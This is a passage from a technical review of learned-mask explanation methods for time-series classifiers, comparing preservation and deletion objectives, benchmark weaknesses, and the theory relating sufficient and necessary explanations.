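Mask fitting took 3.58 seconds per patient in the clinical experiment and 49.8 seconds per series on the Hidden Markov benchmark. Most of the difference arises because Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted masks of 11 sizes on the benchmark, at about 4.5 seconds per mask, but used only one size in the clinical experiment.

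Dynamask did not keep its lead in Enguehard's rerun. When 20% of the inputs were replaced with the patient's averages, 99.0% of predicted classes stayed the same for Dynamask and 98.1% for ExtremalMask, where lower is better. Only one of the nine methods did worse than Dynamask. But Enguehard describes Dynamask as a preservation method, so the rerun may not have used the deletion variant. The rerun does show that a preservation mask can lead on a test that seems suited to deletion masks.

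### What carries over to time series

The results on photographs are mostly of historical interest for time-series data. They come from convolutional image networks of the 2010s, and some of the reasons deletion worked there apply poorly to a clinical model. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many similar dog breeds, so a small deletion can move a prediction to a similar class. The mortality model has only two outcomes and no similar classes, so a deletion has to bring an 80% risk of death below 50% to reverse the prediction.

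Wagner and colleagues' defence also doesn't apply directly to the recurrent networks in these experiments, because it assumes that an activation of zero means that a feature is absent. In a GRU cell, some activations are gates that control how much of the previous state to keep, and a gate value of zero can have just as much effect as a value of one.

The question of which inputs a prediction needs carries over well to time series. Enguehard masked the last 12 hours of the record for patients the model predicted would die, and every prediction changed to survival. Masking early hours had little effect. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that their deletion masks also concentrated on later hours, which they attribute to the short memory of recurrent networks. It is useful for a clinician to know that the predictions of death depend on the final quarter of the record, which Enguehard's test showed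 without a learned mask.

Results for individual series are less consistent. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applied the deletion test to 30 sales series, using importance scores from a counterfactual method. Masking positions from most to least important damaged the forecasts much faster than masking them in random order. But the effect varied so much between series that its standard deviation was comparable to its mean, so a good average is weak evidence that a particular explanation is right.

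There are also learned masks for time series that aim to change the prediction. *Info-CELS* (2024) credits an earlier method, CELS, with introducing them as a way to generate counterfactuals. CELS takes the most similar series that belongs to a different class, which *M-CELS* (2024) calls the nearest unlike neighbour, and copies its values into the important time steps:

$$x' = x \odot (1-\theta) + nun \odot \theta$$

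Here $nun$ is the neighbour, $\theta$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The replacement values are real observations, although the joins between the two series may not be realistic. In a case study on the synthetic FreqShapes data, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* found that M-CELS, the version for several features, usually failed to produce a valid counterfactual. The counterfactual mode of TimeX++ succeeded on the same data with fewer modifications than two other competing methods, so the failure of M-CELS does not extend to every method that tries to change the prediction.

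## Whether deletion fails or was given a poor loss

The main experimental evidence against deletion on time series is an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method and keeps the rest. Enguehard fitted ExtremalMask to the Hidden Markov benchmark with the preservation objective and again with a deletion objective, and deletion scored far worse. This could mean either that deletion suits such data badly or that this particular version of it did not work. Later methods that use preservation include ContraLSP, from *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024).

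### The deletion objective and its scores

Enguehard's deletion objective does not push the prediction as far away as possible. It pulls the prediction towards $f(0)$, the model's output on a series made up entirely of zeros:

$$\arg\min_{m,\;\Theta}\;\; \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert NN(x)\rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(0),\, f(\Phi(x,m))\big)$$

The first term penalizes replacing inputs, the second penalizes large replacement values, and the third is smallest when the output equals $f(0)$. Like the preservation loss, this loss has a lower bound, so the lack of one cannot explain the failure here.

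| Objective | AUP | AUR | Information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 0.885 | 0.781 | 1,536 | 34.1 |
| Deletion | 0.346 | 0.863 | 1,079 | 68.0 |

Higher is better for every score except entropy. Deletion scores better only on AUR, which is easy to raise by marking too much of the input as relevant. One input in three is relevant, so a uniform mask has an AUP of 0.333 and an AUR equal to the mask's value. A uniform mask of 0.863 would therefore score almost the same as the deletion mask on both measures.

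Crabbé and van der Schaar interpreted a milder case of this pattern the same way. In their tests, Integrated Gradients had an AUR of 0.78 but an AUP of only 0.56, and it gave 87% of the inputs a score above 0.5.

Judging by these averages, the deletion mask seems to have barely separated relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. If its precision was 0.346 at every threshold, the mask values averaged about 0.82 on irrelevant inputs and 0.86 on relevant ones. The mask was not constant, though. A constant 0.863 on the 200 relevant inputs of a series would give an information of 398 and an entropy of 80. The reported information is much higher, so some entries must have been very close to 1.

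### Which way the mask pointed

A mask that hardly distinguishes between inputs could have two causes, which call for opposite remedies. In Enguehard's formula, an entry of 1 keeps an input and an entry of 0 replaces it. If the scores come from $m$, values around 0.86 mean the method kept most of the series, so the size penalty was probably too strong. If they come from $1-m$, the method replaced nearly everything, so the penalty was probably too weak.

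The tint function for ExtremalMask passes on the mask without flipping it in both the preservation game and the deletion game. The class that stores the mask or the script that computes the scores could still flip it. The time_interpret documentation describes the switch between the two games, but not what a high value means in deletion mode.

The scores do not settle the matter either. Entropy is the same for $m$ and $1-m$, so it cannot show which was scored. If the scores come from $m$ and the penalty had kept every irrelevant input at exactly 1, an AUR of 0.863 would limit the AUP to about 0.30, slightly below the reported figure. If they come from $1-m$ and deletion had worked, the AUP would be close to 1. In both cases, the reported scores do not match a mask that finished training as intended. Scoring both $m$ and $1-m$ would quickly show which one the published figures describe.

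### Why the two games should agree here

With $f(0)$ as the target, the two objectives are more alike than their names suggest. Suppose that every replacement value is zero, that the mask contains only zeros and ones, and that the prediction loss is the squared error, which is the default in time_interpret. Let $S$ be the set of marked inputs, $x_S$ the series with only those inputs kept, and $x_{\setminus S}$ the series with only those inputs replaced. The two prediction losses are

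$$\text{preservation: } \big(f(x)-f(x_S)\big)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{deletion: } \big(f(0)-f(x_{\setminus S})\big)^2$$

For any model, both losses equal $(f(x)-f(0))^2$ if $S$ is empty, because $x_S$ is then all zeros and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the original series. Both are zero if $S$ contains every input. If each input adds a fixed amount to the output, regardless of the other inputs, the losses are equal for every $S$, because both measure what the unmarked inputs contribute.

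A model that had learned the benchmark's rule exactly would meet this condition, because its output at each step depends on a single input. In the worked example with $x_2 = 1.6$, marking $x_2$ lowers the squared error by 0.110 in both games. With cross-entropy, it lowers the loss by 0.240 in the preservation game and 0.291 in the deletion game, so deletion, if anything, rewards marking the right input slightly more.

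A real network has to infer the hidden state from the features, so the inputs do interact. The table shows how the best possible predictor would respond at a typical step in each state, given the printed transition probabilities. This predictor weights the two label rules by the probability of each state given the three readings. It outputs 0.5 when all three readings are zero.

| Typical step | Original output | Only the relevant feature kept | Only the relevant feature replaced |
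|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, feature 3 relevant | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.497 |
| State 0, feature 2 relevant | 0.820 | 0.774 | 0.594 |

In state 1, keeping feature 3 preserves the output, and replacing it brings the output almost exactly to 0.5. In state 0, replacing feature 2 with zero makes the readings look more like state 1, so the predictor switches to using feature 3 and its output stops at 0.594. Marking any other single feature still gives a worse result in both games.

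A trained network will differ from this ideal predictor, and learned masks can take values between 0 and 1, but those differences alone probably could not reduce AUP from 0.885 to 0.346. A fault in the setup, training or scoring of the deletion game seems more likely than one in the idea of deletion.

### The weights and the replacement network

Enguehard reports searching over the penalty weights only for the preservation game, and time_interpret uses the resulting weights of 1 as defaults for both games. Preservation can also perform badly with a poor weight. At $\lambda_1 = 10$, its AUP was 0.30, lower than the deletion game's 0.346.

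It is also unclear how heavily a weight of 1 penalizes each marked input, because the documentation does not specify whether the mask penalty is a sum or a mean over the 600 inputs of a series. Each fully marked input adds $\lambda_1$ to the objective under a sum and $\lambda_1/600$ under a mean. A plain sum combined with a loss on probabilities is unlikely, because a weight of 1 would then have emptied the preservation mask. For a model that had learned the rule, marking one input could lower the squared error by at most 0.25 and the cross-entropy by at most 0.69, which is less than the 1 that fully marking it would add to the penalty.

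The missing weight search for deletion makes the comparison less fair, but it may not explain the result. The two losses have similar sizes in the ideal case, so weights that suit preservation should roughly suit this deletion objective too. They would be badly wrong if the code scaled the terms differently in the two games, or if the trained network behaved very differently from the ideal one.

The replacement network is not an obvious cause of the problem either, because it has little to learn under this objective. Replacing every input with zero produces the series that defines $f(0)$, and zeros also minimise the penalty on the network's output.

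The network can still lower the total penalty slightly by replacing only part of a reading with a value that cancels the rest. For a reading of 0.6, with both weights at 1 and both penalties as sums, replacing all of it with zero adds 1 to the objective. Replacing 77.5% of it with −0.17 also brings it to about zero, but adds only 0.95. A relevant input is then partly marked, whereas the copying shortcut in the preservation game can remove it from the mask altogether.

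The choice of $f(0)$ matters more on MIMIC-III, where Enguehard also ran the ablation, because a record of zeros there describes an average patient. Suppose the model gives that record a 5% risk of death. For a patient with an 80% risk, pulling the output towards 5% is a sensible form of deletion because it finds the readings that set the patient apart from the average. But for a patient with a 5% risk, the prediction already equals the target, so the best mask marks nothing, as in the preservation game. Maximising the change in the prediction could still have found readings that were holding this patient's risk down.

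### The two replications

The two groups that reproduced the 2023 work tested different things. Fan and colleagues checked, among other claims, that preservation does better than deletion. They broadly supported the original conclusions, which makes it less likely that the low deletion score was an accident of one run. The deletion objective or its implementation could still be faulty, because a rerun with the same loss and code would reproduce the fault.

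Bant and colleagues instead revised the deletion loss. The revised game did better than preservation in "certain instances", and they describe it as promising. This suggests that deletion is not fundamentally unsuited to time series, since changing its loss was enough to put it ahead in those instances, but it does not make deletion the better default.

The two findings are compatible, because deletion can do poorly with Enguehard's loss and still compete with preservation under another. Together they are better evidence about the choice of loss than about the choice between preservation and deletion.

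Bant and colleagues also found that the replacement network produced near-constant zeros in the preservation game but recovered meaningful values in the revised deletion game. The preservation result led them to question whether learning the values is important. Enguehard's own tests support this doubt, because plain zeros scored close to learned values.

This difference makes sense, because in the deletion game the network replaces the inputs that matter most, so the values it produces largely determine how the prediction changes. Learned replacement values may therefore be more useful for deletion, although ExtremalMask uses preservation by default. The 2023 ablation could not show this advantage, because with $f(0)$ as the target, zeros were already good enough as replacements.

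Fan and colleagues found no off-distribution inputs in their synthetic test, but if the network mostly outputs zeros, that result also depends on how typical a zero is in that dataset. A vital sign that suddenly jumps to the average during a crisis could be much less typical.

### A constant mask beats the published scores

The Hidden Markov benchmark is also a weak test, because using the same mask for every series, without access to the model, can score well. With the printed transition probabilities, state 1 holds at about 180 of the 200 steps, and feature 3 determines the label at each of those steps. A mask that is 1 for feature 3 at every step and 0 everywhere else marks 200 inputs, about 180 of which are relevant, and misses about 20 relevant ones. Its precision and recall are therefore both about 0.90.

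The next table compares this mask with the published results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant input has a higher mask value than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. The AUPRC of the constant mask uses the common step-by-step calculation.

| Mask | AUP | AUR | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 3 at every step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
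| Dynamask, 2021 scores | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| ExtremalMask, preservation | 0.885 | 0.781 | – | – |
| ExtremalMask, deletion | 0.346 | 0.863 | – | – |

The constant mask has a higher AUP and AUR than either preservation method, and it is only 0.01 behind Dynamask on the other two scores. If its value were 0.9999 instead of 1, it would also beat ExtremalMask on information (about 1,650 versus 1,536) and entropy (0.2 versus 34.1).

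If the data follow the printed probabilities, a high score on this benchmark is thus poor evidence that a method can tell which feature the network relied on at a particular step. A method could miss the relevant feature at every step in state 0 and lose only about a tenth of its recall. A method that marked only feature 3 would reach 0.90, so deletion's AUP of 0.346 suggests a malfunction more than a slight disadvantage.

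However, the data generator may not follow the printed probabilities. Two identical rows are an odd choice for a hidden Markov model and could be a misprint copied from one paper to the next. The *Datasets* page of the time_interpret documentation describes the library's version as the one from the Dynamask paper. It lists settings for the starting probability and the scale of the means but none for the transition probabilities, so it can't be used to check the printed matrix.

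If the first row should be (0.9, 0.1), each state lasts ten steps on average and the two are equally common. The constant mask would then score only 0.5 on AUP and AUR, and ExtremalMask's 0.885 would be evidence that it can tell the two features apart. Counting how often each state occurs in generated data would show whether the row should be (0.9, 0.1). Until someone does this, it would be sensible to report the constant mask as a baseline next to any score on this benchmark.

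### How little the benchmark tests memory

Correcting the matrix would not make the benchmark a good test of temporal explanations, because whatever the transition probabilities, the label at each step depends on one reading from that same step. A corrected matrix would at least let the network use earlier readings to infer the current state, but with the printed matrix those readings carry no information about it. Shuffling all but the first of a series' 200 steps would therefore not change the statistics of the data, and a network without memory could predict the labels as well as a recurrent one.

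The ablation therefore compares the preservation and deletion games on effectively 200 separate problems with three numbers each. Even if the deletion score is free of errors, this comparison cannot show that preservation is better suited to data with dependencies over time.

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran two other synthetic experiments that would make a cleaner check of the deletion code. Each series has 50 features over 50 steps, and a fixed formula replaces the trained network, so nobody has to guess what a network learned. The output is the sum of the squares of the relevant features at the relevant steps and zero at all other steps. Only 5% of the inputs matter. Dynamask had an AUP of 0.99 in both experiments, with an AUR of 0.58 in one and 0.68 in the other.

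This formula adds up separate contributions, so the two losses above are identical for every on/off mask. Preservation and deletion towards $f(0)$ should then find the same inputs, provided the replacement values are zeros and the weights are the same. If deletion still had an AUP near 0.05, the cause would have to be the optimisation or the code. But the output at each step again depends only on that step's readings, so these experiments do not test memory either.

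A better test of memory would use data in which earlier events matter. Enguehard's library includes a dataset based on a Hawkes process, a model in which past events make later ones more likely. The rate of events of type $k$ at time $t$ is

$$r_k(t) = b_k + \sum_{j}\;\sum_{s \in H_j(t)} a_{kj}\, e^{-c_{kj}(t-s)}$$

where $b_k$ is the base rate and $H_j(t)$ is the set of times before $t$ at which events of type $j$ occurred. The number $a_{kj}$ is how strongly such an event raises the rate of type $k$, and $c_{kj}$ is how quickly that effect fades. If $c_{kj} = 1$ per hour, an event from one hour ago adds $0.37\,a_{kj}$ to the rate and an event from five hours ago adds $0.007\,a_{kj}$.

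As Enguehard points out, an event can be very important for one that soon follows it and irrelevant for others. A correct explanation therefore needs a separate mask at each time step. The library can fit these masks with either Dynamask or ExtremalMask, so both the preservation and deletion games could be run on this dataset. Comparing them would test whether preservation has an advantage when a prediction depends on the past.

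## Whether the two objectives pick the same inputs when evidence is repeated

On the Hidden Markov benchmark, a single reading determines each label, so preservation and deletion should select the same inputs. Many real series repeat the same evidence, and the two objectives can then select different inputs even when both work perfectly.

### Two equal spikes

Suppose a series is zero everywhere except for two spikes of height 1, and masked values are replaced with zero. One model's score is the height of the larger spike, so either spike is enough for a full score. Another model's score is the height of the smaller spike, so a full score requires both. The table gives the value of each objective, and the lowest value in each column is the best result for that game.

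| Spikes marked | Larger spike, preservation | Larger spike, deletion | Smaller spike, preservation | Smaller spike, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One | $\lambda - 1$ | $\lambda + 1$ | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| Both | $2\lambda - 1$ | $2\lambda$ | $2\lambda - 1$ | $2\lambda$ |

When either spike suffices, preservation keeps one of them for any $\lambda$ below 1. Deletion has to remove both, because the score stays at 1 until both are gone, and the drop in score outweighs the penalty only for $\lambda$ below 0.5. When the model needs both spikes, preservation keeps both only for $\lambda$ below 0.5, while deletion removes one for any $\lambda$ below 1. At $\lambda = 0.7$, preservation therefore selects a spike only when either one suffices, and deletion only when the model needs both.

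The gap widens with more copies. If any one of $k$ copies is enough for the prediction, preservation still marks one copy when $\lambda$ is below 1, but deletion marks all $k$ only when $\lambda$ is below $1/k$. With 24 hourly copies of a laboratory result, the deletion threshold is about 0.04.

Keeping the mask's area constant does not solve the problem of repeated evidence. If either of two spikes is enough for the prediction and the mask can mark only one, the score stays at 1 whichever spike is deleted, so the deletion mask's selection is uninformative. Dynamask's clinical masks covered a tenth of each record. Where the evidence was spread more widely, enough could have remained after deletion to preserve the prediction, which may be one reason that deleting the marked inputs rarely reversed it.

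### Why time series repeat their evidence

Some repetition comes from the process being measured. An electrocardiogram shows a similar shape at every heartbeat, and a fever lasts for many hours. Some comes from the sensors. A patient's mean blood pressure is nearly a weighted average of the systolic and diastolic pressures, so the three channels carry about as much information as two. Data preparation adds more when it carries laboratory results forward, as in the MIMIC-III task.

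Repeated evidence can make the two objectives pick different inputs only if the model can use one copy in place of another. They pick the same inputs if the model uses only the latest value, or if it averages the copies, since each copy then contributes a fixed share of the score.

The final sigmoid can make repeated pieces of evidence substitutes for one another, even if the model does not take a maximum over them. Suppose the log-odds of disease are −3 without any abnormal heartbeats, and a recording contains six abnormal heartbeats that each add 2.

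| Abnormal beats left in the input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ per beat, the best on/off preservation mask keeps three beats, while the best deletion mask removes all six. For $\lambda$ between about 0.16 and 0.34, the best preservation mask still keeps some beats, while the best deletion mask removes none.

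Gradient descent adds to the deletion objective's disadvantage. If every mask entry starts at 0.5 and a half-replaced beat adds half as much to the log-odds, the model initially receives three beats' worth of evidence. Replacing a little more lowers the probability by only 0.090 per beat, less than the penalty of 0.1, so the deletion mask shrinks back to marking nothing and never reaches the better solution. The preservation mask barely changes, with all six entries finishing at about 0.49, because the L1 penalty is the same for three fully marked beats as for six half-marked ones. That mask at least treats the beats equally, whereas an area constraint would push it toward marking some beats and not others.

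### How sufficient sets and minimal changes are related

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved how the two kinds of answer are related for models that can be written as logical formulas. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs that, when fixed, guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are, and no smaller part of the set does so. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that can change the prediction while all the others stay fixed. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, meaning that it shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation and would miss at least one of them if any input were removed. Each contrastive explanation is likewise a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones.

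When either spike suffices, each spike is an abductive explanation by itself, and the only contrastive explanation contains both. When the model needs both spikes, the only abductive explanation contains both, and each spike is a contrastive explanation by itself. A complete list of one kind of explanation therefore determines the list of the other kind, but a learned mask gives only one entry from a list.

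The number of minimal sufficient sets can differ greatly from the number of minimal changes. For example, a diagnosis might require a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, each visible in ten hourly readings, any one of which is enough. There are then 1,000 minimal sufficient sets, each with one reading per symptom, but only three minimal changes, each altering all ten readings of one symptom. A preservation mask shows one of the 1,000 combinations, while a deletion mask shows all ten readings for one symptom and none for the other two.

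*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) proved the same relationship for rules about sequences of events. In one example, a delivery robot must eventually serve every request and must charge immediately after its battery runs low. The record covers two time steps. The robot receives a request at each step, delivers nothing, and has a low battery at the second. The low battery alone guarantees a violation, because no step remains in which to charge. Making the record compliant would require both changing the battery reading and adding a delivery at the second step, since the requests would otherwise remain unserved. Fionda and colleagues' software can list explanations of both kinds for such rules, while mask fitting returns one set of inputs per run.

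The theorem also assumes a stronger form of sufficiency than masks are usually tested for. A sufficient set must preserve the prediction for all values of the other inputs, but a preservation mask is tested only with the chosen replacement values. In the electrocardiogram example from Ma and colleagues, keeping only the matching dip preserves the prediction and replacing only the raised segment reverses it, so the two sets share no inputs. But the dip is no longer sufficient once the rest of the recording, which counts against a heart attack, is restored.

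*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives a condition that rules this out, though the dip does not meet it. The paper calls a set super-sufficient if it stays sufficient however many other inputs are added. If the sufficient set has this property, or the necessary set has the corresponding one, the two must overlap, provided the permitted error is less than half the distance between the original prediction and the model's average output on replacement values.

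### One copy or all of them

Photographs show the same pattern as the two spikes. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, looked for the smallest region that allows a confident classification by itself, and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In a picture of several seals, the network was still over 90% confident when shown only part of one seal, including its whiskers. They remark that even a person would struggle to recognise the animal from that part alone. The region whose removal prevented a confident classification was larger and covered the evidence for all the seals.

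*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* compares the two kinds of mask on brain scans. In scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient masks marked one or two but never all of them, while the necessary masks covered at least part of each. The sufficient mask would therefore not show a doctor everywhere the model had found bleeding, though a doctor might prefer it for quickly checking whether the model had a good reason for reporting bleeding.

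The method counts a set of inputs as necessary if replacing it returns the model to the uninformed prediction it gives for an average image. This need not reverse the diagnosis. With every haemorrhage in one scan masked, the model still gave a probability of about 0.64, the same as for an average image. Enguehard's deletion objective similarly targets the model's output on a series of zeros.

Repeated evidence should make deletion masks larger than preservation masks, but Wagner and colleagues generally found deletion masks smaller on photographs. Classifying their dog breeds is more like the case where the model needs both spikes, because losing any one of several details can change the prediction. Which mask is larger depends on how the model combines evidence, so no general rule holds for time series.

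### Objectives that play both games

One remedy is to ask a single mask to satisfy both requirements. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that puts many explanation methods into one notation, writes the combined objective as

$$S^* = \arg\max_S\; u(S) - \gamma\,u(D\setminus S) - \lambda|S|$$

where $D$ contains all the inputs, $u(S)$ is the model's score when it receives only those in $S$, and $\gamma$ sets the importance of the deletion part. The hybrid game of Fong and colleagues is the case $\gamma = 1$ with the size fixed in advance.

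For the two spikes with $\gamma = 1$, the combined objective is −1 if the mask marks neither, $-\lambda$ if it marks one and $1 - 2\lambda$ if it marks both. These values are the same for both models. The combined objective therefore marks both spikes for any $\lambda$ below 1, a wider range of penalties than in the single game that would have had to mark both. But the mask no longer shows whether either spike alone would have been enough, so finding that out still requires testing the spikes separately.

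The combined mask is also usually larger. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proves that if the best sufficient set has $\tau_1$ inputs and the best necessary set has $\tau_2$, some set meets the combined target with at least $\max(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ and fewer than $\tau_1+\tau_2$ inputs. The proof assumes that both sets keep their property when inputs are added. If sufficiency has weight $\alpha$ and necessity has weight $1-\alpha$, a combined error of $\epsilon$ guarantees a sufficiency error of at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ and a necessity error of at most $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$. At equal weights, a combined error of 0.05 therefore means that each error is at most 0.1.

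Dabkowski and Gal had already trained a network to produce such masks in 2017. In simplified notation, they minimised

$$-\ln p_{\text{in}} + w_1\,p_{\text{out}}^{\,r} + w_2\,\bar{M} + w_3\,J(M)$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the probability of the class when the classifier receives only the marked region, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is its probability when the classifier receives only the rest. $\bar{M}$ is the average mask value, $J(M)$ penalises jumps between neighbouring pixels, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are weights. The first term rewards a high probability from the marked region, and the second rewards a low one from everything else. They set the exponent $r$ to 0.3 on ImageNet, which keeps the pressure on when the remaining probability is already small: reducing it from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers the powered term only from 0.81 to 0.25.

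They trained the network on 250,000 photographs. To stop it from exploiting one kind of replacement, they used a blurred picture half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. The trained network produced more than a hundred masks a second. On GoogLeNet, boxes drawn around its masks missed the object in 36.9% of images, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's deletion masks and 46.3% for a box in the centre. The older method also fitted each mask separately, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the combined objective helped.

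In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) changed the objective while keeping the masking network the same. With a fixed classifier, the best network trained on one objective had a localisation error of 39.7%, and the best network trained on both had 35.7%. But the combined network did worse on other measures, such as average precision over pixels, where it scored 57.3 and one of the single-objective networks scored 64.2. These measures all reward finding the object, which is not always what the classifier used.

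The improvement required more tuning. Phang and colleagues found that setting separate size penalties for the two parts was highly beneficial, and their best combined network used a weight of 10 for the deletion part and 1 for the preservation part. Time series whose relevant inputs are unknown would have no object boxes to guide the choice of these weights.

### How TimePNS looks for necessary inputs

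TimePNS, the 2026 method of Ma and colleagues, is an attempt to meet both requirements on time series. Besides the probability of necessity given earlier, they define a probability of sufficiency and a joint probability:

$$\mathrm{PS}(M) = P\big(\hat y_{\text{keep}} = \hat y \;\big|\; \hat y_{\text{replace}} \neq \hat y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PNS}(M) = P\big(\hat y_{\text{keep}} = \hat y,\; \hat y_{\text{replace}} \neq \hat y\big)$$

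In the earlier example of 100 draws, the marked inputs passed both tests in 60. Keeping them failed to preserve the class in 20 draws. If replacing them changed the class in 15 of those 20, PS is 60/(60 + 15), or 0.8.

Unlike the test in the preservation game, PS counts only draws in which replacing the marked inputs changes the class. If the model that needs only one of the two spikes predicts the positive class when its score exceeds 0.5, and one spike is marked, then keeping that spike always preserves the prediction but replacing it never changes the class. There are then no draws to count, and PS is undefined. PNS is 0 for one spike and 1 for both, whether the model needs one spike or both, so like the combined objective it identifies the full set but not how the model combines the spikes.

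Ma and colleagues consider PNS too computationally demanding to optimise directly, so they train TimePNS in two stages. The first stage trains two parts together. One is a network that proposes on/off masks and learns to preserve the classifier's output when random values replace the unmarked inputs. The other is an encoder that summarises the series as a few hidden factors at each time step, with a decoder that turns them back into a series. For each factor, another network learns the residual, which is the part of the factor's value that does not follow from earlier factors or from other factors at the same step.

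As described earlier, the second stage changes one factor at one time step while holding the residuals of the others fixed. If a factor keeps 80% of its value from each hour to the next, lowering it by 1 at hour 10 lowers it by 0.8 at hour 11, 0.64 at hour 12 and about 0.33 at hour 15. The factor's necessity score is the resulting fall in the probability of the original class, or zero if the first-stage mask failed to preserve the prediction.

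A small network, the gate, then learns how much of each factor to keep. It is trained to preserve the classifier's prediction and to follow the rise and fall of the necessity scores over time. The filtered factors go back into the mask network, which produces the final mask.

This design can handle repeated copies of a single measurement. If a high potassium result fills 24 hours, replacing one cell leaves 23 copies, but changing a hidden factor at the hour of the blood test could change all the copies that follow. The design cannot handle independent repetition this way. If two separate spikes are each sufficient for the prediction, changing either one leaves the prediction intact, so both necessity scores are zero. The training loss, as printed, compares the gate with each factor's scores after subtracting their average over time. When the scores are all zero, the comparison does not guide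 the gate, and the final mask depends on the parts of the training that preserve the prediction.

Ma and colleagues tested TimePNS on transformer classifiers using five-fold cross-validation. The table shows AUPRC on the three synthetic datasets for TimePNS and the three other methods that learn masks.

| Method | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | FreqShapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimePNS | 0.746 | 0.919 | 0.857 |
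| TimeX++ | 0.666 | 0.896 | 0.829 |
| TimeX | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.832 |
| Dynamask | 0.314 | 0.139 | 0.220 |

The other baselines, CoRTX, WinIT and SGT-GRAD, also scored below TimePNS on all three. TimePNS has a modest advantage over TimeX and TimeX++, though TimeX++ had the higher AUP on LowVar, 0.814 against 0.758. Ma and colleagues did not compare TimePNS with ExtremalMask or a deletion-only method, so these results don't establish whether the hidden factors work better than a plain deletion mask.

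On three real datasets (Epilepsy, ERing and ArticularyWordRecognition), TimePNS did best both when the classifier received only the top-ranked positions and when it received everything else. In the earlier test of positions that only one of two methods marked, TimePNS won five of six comparisons on confidently classified samples. That test measures the absolute change in the probability of the true class, so a position also scores well if replacing it raises that probability.

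Adding the second stage improved both sufficiency and necessity on the real datasets, especially necessity. This supports the design, but the second stage adds a gate, more training and the necessity scores at once. A version with the same gate but shuffled necessity scores would show how much the scores contribute.

TimePNS also depends on a correct causal model. The hidden factors must correspond to separate causes, and the model must correctly specify which factors can influence others within the same time step. The method further assumes that approximations meant for small changes hold for its interventions, which may be large. On real recordings nobody knows the true factors, so an error in the causal model could be mistaken for a property of the classifier.

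### Whether sufficient masks are unfaithful

Ma and colleagues argue that masks based on sufficiency can mark inputs that merely accompany the real evidence, and so misrepresent what the model relies on. The objection is partly right, but it combines two situations. Suppose a classifier uses systolic pressure and ignores diastolic pressure, which rises and falls with it. Keeping only the diastolic readings and replacing the rest with zeros will not preserve the prediction, however strong the correlation, so marking those readings does not help a preservation mask meet its objective.

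If the classifier uses both pressures and either is enough, the mask may mark only one. The model does respond to the marked readings, but the mask is incomplete, because the unmarked pressure also influences the model. The TimeX mask whose marked readings could be deleted with only a 0.001 change in the model's confidence is probably incomplete in this way, since the unmarked half of the recording could support the prediction almost as well.

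Measuring necessity can mislead in the opposite direction, especially when a method tests one input at a time. The table shows three scores described in *Explaining by Removing* for each of the two spikes. The Shapley value averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

| Score for each spike | Either spike suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score when only this spike is removed | 0 | 1 |
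| Rise in the score when only this spike is added | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When either spike is enough for the prediction, neither is necessary, so a method that looked only for individually necessary inputs would report that the model used none. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, describes a similar case, in which a beetle grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, neither mutation is necessary but the temperature is, so an account based on necessity would give the temperature as the explanation. That is a reasonable answer to why the beetle's wings grew in the heat, but a poor one for a geneticist looking for the genes involved.

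A deletion mask avoids this error by removing whole sets, if the penalty is low enough and the optimiser finds the set. But it can still mark inputs that the model ignores because they correlate with inputs it uses, the same fault that Ma and colleagues attribute to sufficiency. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* includes an experiment on smiling faces in which a generative model repaints whatever the mask removes. When the mask removed only the mouth, the generator kept painting smiles, because the cheeks and eyes implied one. The necessary mask therefore also included the dimples and eyes, and half of the repainted faces then lacked a smile. Even for a classifier that looked only at mouths, the mask would have had to cover the dimples and eyes to keep the generator from restoring the smile.

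Analysts can look for repeated evidence with existing methods by fitting a preservation mask, replacing the inputs it marks, and fitting another to what remains, until the remaining inputs no longer preserve the prediction. Suppose this gives five separate sufficient sets, each enough to preserve the prediction. If adding real readings to a sufficient set never breaks the prediction, every deletion mask that works must include at least one input from each set, so it needs at least five inputs. Replacing all five sets breaks the prediction, so the smallest deletion mask has at most as many inputs as the five sets combined. Dynamask took 3.58 seconds per patient in its clinical experiment, and at that speed five rounds would take about 18 seconds.

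## How the choice of replacement values affects each objective and its test scores

A learned mask is only as reliable as the model's responses to the altered series. Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure is 80, and a mask replaces the diastolic and mean pressures with dataset averages of 60 and 78. The model receives a mean pressure almost as high as the systolic pressure, which no real patient has. It still returns a probability, and gradient descent uses it to adjust the mask.

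### How each game can exploit the model

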